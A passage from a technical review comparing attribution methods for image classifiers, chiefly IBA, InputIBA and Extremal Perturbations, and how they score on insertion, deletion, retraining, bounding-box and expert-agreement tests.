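| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These correlations don't match the rankings printed in the same paper, which give −0.36 and 0.76 for the insertion test. The two columns also use different standards, because the appendix ranks methods by supporting pixels in one and by all relevant pixels in the other. Comparing both insertion rankings with the printed ranking for supporting pixels gives a correlation of −0.36 with the reactions and −0.40 without, which is no improvement. If the ranking for all relevant pixels is used instead, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.76 when the reactions are left out.

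The descriptions of the network also contradict each other. The main text describes the second version as free of these reactions, but the appendix describes it as still susceptible to them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is clearer that such reactions can distort results, because the team built them into the network and saw their influence elsewhere. For instance, Integrated Gradients became much more precise when its starting image was the true background colour instead of black.

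This environment can't show whether IBA's own noise causes a similar problem. The simulated reactions occur in the colour detector, so methods that change the image can trigger them. IBA adds its noise later, in the eighth layer of the counting module, so it can't trigger them. In a trained network, the layers after the bottleneck might also react badly to activations they have never received.

Researchers still use removal tests on ordinary classifiers, and the results are sometimes hard to reconcile. *AgroVisNet* (2026) evaluates Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a leaf-disease classifier with 200 test images. In the insertion test, the maps scored 0.932 and 0.925, better than the 0.902 for a random order. In the deletion test, where a lower score is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for a random order.

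*AgroVisNet* attributes the deletion result to evidence spread over the whole leaf, much of which remains after a compact region is removed. The network may also react to the pattern of removal itself. Pixels missing at random all over a leaf may resemble the training images less than a single missing area does, and the prediction could collapse sooner for that reason alone. The areas under the curves don't distinguish between these explanations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes the insertion and deletion areas directly, which could also favor rankings that trigger such reactions.

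### Comparison with medical experts

Doctors' marks of disease in an image have the same weakness as bounding boxes, because they show what people would use. A network may reach the same diagnosis from the text on an X-ray or from the scanner's settings, and a faithful map would then not match the doctor's marks. A map could also match the marks perfectly by outlining a conspicuous cell that the network doesn't use.

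*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* compared Grad-CAM maps with the regions that experts identified, and the two aligned strongly in 74.7% of cases. In 86.7% of evaluations, the experts reported more trust after seeing the explanations. The paper nevertheless warns that agreement with experts can't establish faithfulness, and treats the maps as an aid to communication.

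For IBA, Sadafi and colleagues made a similar comparison in their leukaemia study. A medical expert marked the relevant features in a small subset of the blood cells, and the team compared these marks by eye with the maps from all four attribution methods they tested. In two of the example cells, all four methods agreed with the expert. In the others, the methods marked different regions and only sometimes matched the expert. The paper does not quantify the agreement and leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

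IBA marked structures in the nucleus in some cells and abnormal cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) in others. In one dark violet cell, it marked details that Sadafi and colleagues say escape the human eye. That may be true, but the comparison with the expert can't show it, because no result can count against a method if agreement counts in its favour and disagreement counts as a discovery. IBA was also among the best methods in the retraining test on the same dataset. That test is more relevant because its outcome depends on a network, although a retrained network may use different features from the original.

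In the study by Demir and colleagues, the four physicians who mostly preferred IBA to Grad-CAM also rated how well IBA located the disease, on a four-point scale from satisfactory to unacceptable. The 30 lung scans covered every grade of severity. Most ratings were good, and only a few maps were rated partial or poor. The paper shows the votes in charts but doesn't state the totals.

The classifier behind these maps was much less impressive, labelling 73.87% of the test scans correctly, with a sensitivity of 74.71% and a specificity of 71.05%. Of the 1,110 scans in the dataset, 856 came from patients with Covid-19, and the test set had the same proportions. Labelling every scan as Covid-19 would therefore have been correct about 77% of the time. The classifier learned to separate the two groups to some extent, but it missed about a quarter of the patients with Covid-19. If most of its maps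 look right to physicians, that may be partly because the lesions are conspicuous.

The classifier's errors also complicate the comparison with Grad-CAM. Demir and colleagues blame Grad-CAM for marking disease in a healthy scan, but the classifier wrongly predicted Covid-19 for about 29% of healthy scans. If it misclassified this scan, a faithful map should mark the regions that led to the error, even though a physician would see no disease there.

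Masking the maps could have hidden other mistakes. The team used outlines of the lungs to remove any attribution outside the lungs from both methods' maps, so the physicians couldn't have seen whether the classifier relied on the edge of the scan or on the patient's position.

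## Is noise in a hidden layer better than a mask on the pixels?

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared IBA with Extremal Perturbations, which masks pixels, on one network, VGG-16. IBA did better when they inserted or deleted pixels in the order of their scores, but Extremal Perturbations did better when they compared the maps with bounding boxes. These results can't show whether the noise or the choice of layer made the difference, because the methods differ in several ways at once. Besides working on pixels, Extremal Perturbations uses blur instead of noise, fixes how much of the image stays sharp and maximizes the raw score of the class.

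### How Extremal Perturbations finds a mask

Earlier pixel masks came from a loss with three terms: the score of the class, the size of the mask and the irregularity of its shape. These terms have different units, so there is no natural way to weight them, and different weights give different masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* avoids this by fixing the area a in advance:

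mₐ = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m that cover a fraction a of the image

Here Φ is the raw score of the class and m ⊗ x is the image x with the mask applied. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel sharp, 0 blurs it the most, and values in between blur it less.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalizes their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. If an image has 10 pixels and the target area is 20%, the list contains eight zeros and two ones. A mask with a value of 0.2 everywhere has the right total, but its penalty is 1.6. A mask with two ones and eight zeros has no penalty, wherever the two ones are. The penalty also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1.

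IBA's blur would reduce an isolated 1 in the mask to a small fraction. Extremal Perturbations takes the largest weighted value in the neighbourhood instead, so a 1 stays a 1 and the mask falls off gradually around it. In practice it uses a soft maximum, because an exact maximum would send a gradient to only one value at a time.

The optimization starts with the whole image sharp and takes 1,600 steps. The method repeats this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and reports the smallest area at which the class scores at least as high as on the original image. In one example, keeping about 15% of the image sharp gave a higher score than the whole image, so the method, like IBA, can make a network more confident than it originally was.

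The same paper also masks a hidden layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, by multiplying each of its 528 channels by a mask value. In one example, 25 channels were enough to match the original score. So masks without noise can work in hidden layers, just as InputIBA's noise works on pixels.

### Bits or a percentage of the image

Schulz and colleagues consider it an advantage that IBA's scores are measured in bits, an absolute unit. Individual values in a pixel mask have no such unit. In Extremal Perturbations, a mask value of 0.5 means half the maximum blur, which doesn't determine how much information about the pixel remains.

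But the smallest sufficient area does have a unit, and it is easy to interpret. If a tenth of a photograph is enough for the network to predict the label, anyone can check by giving it the masked photograph. Bits are harder to interpret because IBA's total is a loose upper bound that depends on β.

Area is also a crude measure because a tenth of the image counts the same whether it shows empty sky or a face. Blur leaves colours and large shapes visible, so the network may recognize a beach partly from the blurred blue and yellow around the sharp region. IBA blocks information more strictly, since an activation with λ = 0 passes no information on. This advantage of noise over blur follows from the mathematics, not from an experiment.

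### Choosing β instead of an area

IBA doesn't require choosing an area in advance, so the amount of information it lets through can differ from image to image. This helps when the evidence varies in size. If an object covers 3% of the image, a mask that shows 10% of it has to include some background, and if the object covers 40%, the same mask can show only a quarter of the object.

However, β has much the same role as the area setting in Extremal Perturbations. It sets how heavily IBA penalizes information and lets the amount vary, whereas Extremal Perturbations fixes the amount directly. IBA users must also choose a layer, which determines how finely the method can divide the image. Neither the image nor the network determines which β or layer to use.

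Extremal Perturbations can try several mask areas instead of fixing one, but this takes more computation, and the user must still choose other settings, such as the strength of the blur and the score the mask must reach. Widely spaced areas can also make the mask larger than necessary. With the six areas above, an image that needs only an 11% mask gets a 20% mask.

Masks for different areas may also select different parts of the image. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) points out that Extremal Perturbations computes each mask from scratch and can select different regions from run to run. In a photograph of two dogs, the mask for 5% of the image could show one dog and the mask for 10% the other. The 2019 paper found that the score rose with the area in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, up to the smallest sufficient area. The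 masks could still switch regions in those images, because a larger mask can score higher without containing the smaller one.

The 2025 method uses a neural network to generate the masks. Its mean precision on ImageNet was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for Extremal Perturbations. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with rough boxes around objects, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

### Noise that resembles the activations

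IBA matches its noise to each activation, which may disturb the network less than altering pixels does. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) removed random patches from images and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed sooner than those of a small vision transformer, so the advantage of gentler replacements may be smaller for transformers. This finding may not apply to Extremal Perturbations, which uses blur instead of removing patches.

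Matching each activation separately doesn't make the noise realistic as a whole. Suppose neighbouring activations have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and IBA replaces them with independent noise of the same variance. The next layer then receives unusual values:

| What a filter computes | Standard deviation, real activations | Standard deviation, independent noise |
|---|---|---|
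| Average of nine activations | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Difference between two neighbours | 0.63 | 1.41 |

A filter that averages its window responds too weakly to the noise, and one that detects edges responds more than twice as strongly as usual. Blur has the opposite effect, because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A sharp object in front of a blurred background resembles an ordinary photograph with a shallow depth of field, so it isn't obvious that IBA's noise is less disruptive than blur.

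Sarpong and Commey describe two general ways to replace missing features. A method can ignore the rest of the input, or it can draw values that are plausible given the features that remain. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent. IBA's noise ignores the remaining activations, so it has the same weakness as many pixel-level replacements.

Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether matched noise disturbs a network less than blur. A simple test would be to replace the same random regions with matched noise and with blur, then compare the predictions. Fitted masks are unsuitable for this test because they are optimized to preserve the prediction.

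A related comparison favours noise, but in another type of method. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, start with independent Gaussian noise for every pixel and gradually concentrate it around the real image. As they do so, they attribute the change in the network's average output to the pixels. They compare this method with seven others, including Blur-IG, which follows a path of decreasing blur. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the noise method clearly led on two measures that use the sign of the scores, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Its lead was smaller when the test ignored signs. IBA and Extremal Perturbations give no signed scores, so the result is only weak evidence for noise in their case.

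### Room for adversarial patterns

An optimizer that can change every pixel may find an unnatural pattern that raises the class score without showing what the network normally uses. According to the 2019 paper, earlier work found that unrestricted searches over pixel masks usually produced such patterns, so Extremal Perturbations allows only smooth masks.

Hidden layers might leave less room for this. IBA can't add a fine pattern to the image, and its mask has to preserve the prediction under fresh noise at every step, so a solution that depends on one exact set of values tends to fail. But IBA also has more values to adjust, since its layer in VGG-16 has eight times as many activations as the image has pixels. Smoothing links neighbouring positions but not channels, so the optimizer can still adjust each of the 512 channels independently.

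The grid artifacts that appear without smoothing show that hidden masks can overfit too. The mask is also flexible enough to correct most of ResNet-50's errors, though this isn't necessarily an adversarial effect, because the image may contain real evidence for the right label. One could compare the two methods by fitting both to randomly chosen wrong labels and counting how often each makes the network predict them. So far, the claim that hidden layers are safer is supported only by argument, and both methods are known to need smoothing.

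### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues compared IBA, InputIBA and Extremal Perturbations on 1,000 images whose bounding boxes cover less than a third of the picture. They used Effective Heat Ratios to measure how well the attributions agreed with the boxes. At each threshold in a series, they took the pixels that scored above it, added up the attribution inside the box, and divided by the total number of pixels above the threshold. The final score is the area under the curve of these ratios.

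The insertion and deletion tests used 2,000 images and changed 10 pixels at a time, starting with those with the highest attribution scores. Deleted pixels became black. The insertion test restored pixels to a blurred copy of the image rather than a black canvas, which was considered more likely to cause adversarial effects. Higher scores are better except in the deletion test.

| Method | Effective Heat Ratios | Insertion | Deletion |
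|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| IBA | 0.356 | 0.713 | 0.090 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.421 | 0.676 | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.283 | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.132 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.183 | 0.430 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.155 | 0.358 | 0.210 |

The standard errors are at most 0.007, so the gaps between IBA and Extremal Perturbations are too large to be due to chance. IBA and InputIBA are practically tied on insertion.

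Zhang and colleagues attribute IBA's lower box score to its low resolution. But pixel masks can lose detail too. In their dog example, the smooth mask from Extremal Perturbations lost the dog's outline and covered only the snout, which was enough for the prediction.

How Effective Heat Ratios treat the size of the scores may also matter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the measure using a map with a score of 1 throughout the box and 0 elsewhere. If the score inside the box is only 0.25, the result is much lower, even though the map marks the same pixels. The measure therefore favours maps whose marked pixels all score near the maximum. Extremal Perturbations produces almost binary masks, whereas an IBA map may have a few peaks and many moderate values.

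Guided Backpropagation ties with Extremal Perturbations at 0.421 although it fails the randomization check, so a good box score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Insertion and deletion are more relevant to what the network uses, and IBA leads Extremal Perturbations on both. It leads on insertion even though that test starts from a blurred image, which resembles what Extremal Perturbations uses during optimization. But the comparison may underestimate Extremal Perturbations. Zhang and colleagues fixed the size of its mask at 10% for the box test and left it at the software's default for the others. A single, nearly binary mask barely ranks the pixels inside or outside it, so with a mask of 10%, the order of the remaining 90% would be largely arbitrary.

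The 2019 paper avoided this problem in its ranking test by adding up masks for four areas and smoothing the result before finding the highest-scoring point. On PASCAL VOC, this point lay on the object in 88.0% of cases for VGG-16, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better, with 90.4% against 88.9%. It would be fairer to compare IBA with such combined masks on insertion and deletion.

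InputIBA's deletion score is half of IBA's, and lower is better. Small black patches scattered over an object could disrupt the network more than a single black area, which would favour methods that produce detailed maps. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients also produce detailed maps and have the worst deletion scores. InputIBA's advantage over Extremal Perturbations isn't evidence against masking pixels, because InputIBA masks pixels too.

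Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do little to update these results. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* compares bottleneck methods with RISE, which uses random rather than optimized pixel masks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion and deletion tests on newer methods, but its results table includes neither IBA nor Extremal Perturbations.

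### Retraining after removal

The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on the altered ones. If the new network's accuracy is much lower, the removed pixels presumably contained important information.

Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, because retraining on ImageNet would have taken too much computation. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in steps of 10 points and trained a new classifier each time. For Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations all did better, with Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations slightly ahead. Smoothing the InputIBA maps closed this gap.

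Smoothing didn't necessarily make InputIBA's explanations better. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) point out that smoothing a finished map uses no information about the network, so it can't make the map more informative about the network. Yet Gaussian smoothing improved the ROAR result in 76 of their 81 comparisons across three datasets.

They also compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. A network retrained on images with half their pixels removed was 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depends on what the network uses, but neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered gaps and not for a large hole. ROAR therefore gives an advantage to methods that highlight connected areas, such as smooth pixel masks and Grad-CAM.

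The shape of the removed region can also distort the result in the other direction. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map marks the object, so removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained classifier can use the position of the hole to find the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

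They express this with mutual information, where C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image:

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

I(x′;C|M) is the information about C in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is meant to measure. I(C;M) is the information about C in the mask's shape, and I(C;M|x′) is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels all have the same unusual colour, the mask is visible in the image, so I(C;M|x′) is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full.

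On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from one averaged version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. Some of the poor ROAR results for detailed methods may therefore come from recognizable holes rather than wrong attributions. This could also have worsened InputIBA's results before smoothing.

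Rong and colleagues reduce the problem by filling each hole with a weighted average of its surroundings and a little noise. This removes the need for retraining and cuts the test's running time to less than 1% of what it was. Song and colleagues found that smoothing still gives better results on this test, in 78 of 81 comparisons. So the slight lead of Extremal Perturbations in ROAR is weak evidence that pixel masks are more faithful.

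### Cost and suitable uses

IBA needs far fewer evaluations of the network, at 100 per map, compared with 1,600 steps for one mask from Extremal Perturbations and 9,600 for all six areas. IBA first has to measure the activations on up to 10,000 images, but its total is still lower after about seven maps, even compared with making a single pixel mask per image. These are counts of evaluations, not measured times, and software can process several masks at once. InputIBA loses this advantage, taking 24 seconds per image. For comparison, *Learn to Rank* reports 0.014 seconds for Grad-CAM and 0.016 for its own method.

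IBA suits a convolutional classifier when someone needs maps for many images and approximate regions are enough. It is also better for ranking regions, given the insertion and deletion results and its higher rank for finding supporting pixels in *AttributionLab*'s colour task.

Extremal Perturbations is more useful for testing a claim about the image itself, such as whether a small visible part is enough for the network to predict the label. The user can inspect the masked image and run the network on it again. The method also doesn't need a hidden layer whose positions match the image, so it is easier to apply to unfamiliar networks. InputIBA makes sense when fine detail matters more than speed.

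To find redundant evidence, such as a second dog, it is better to use Inverse IBA or the deletion version of Extremal Perturbations.
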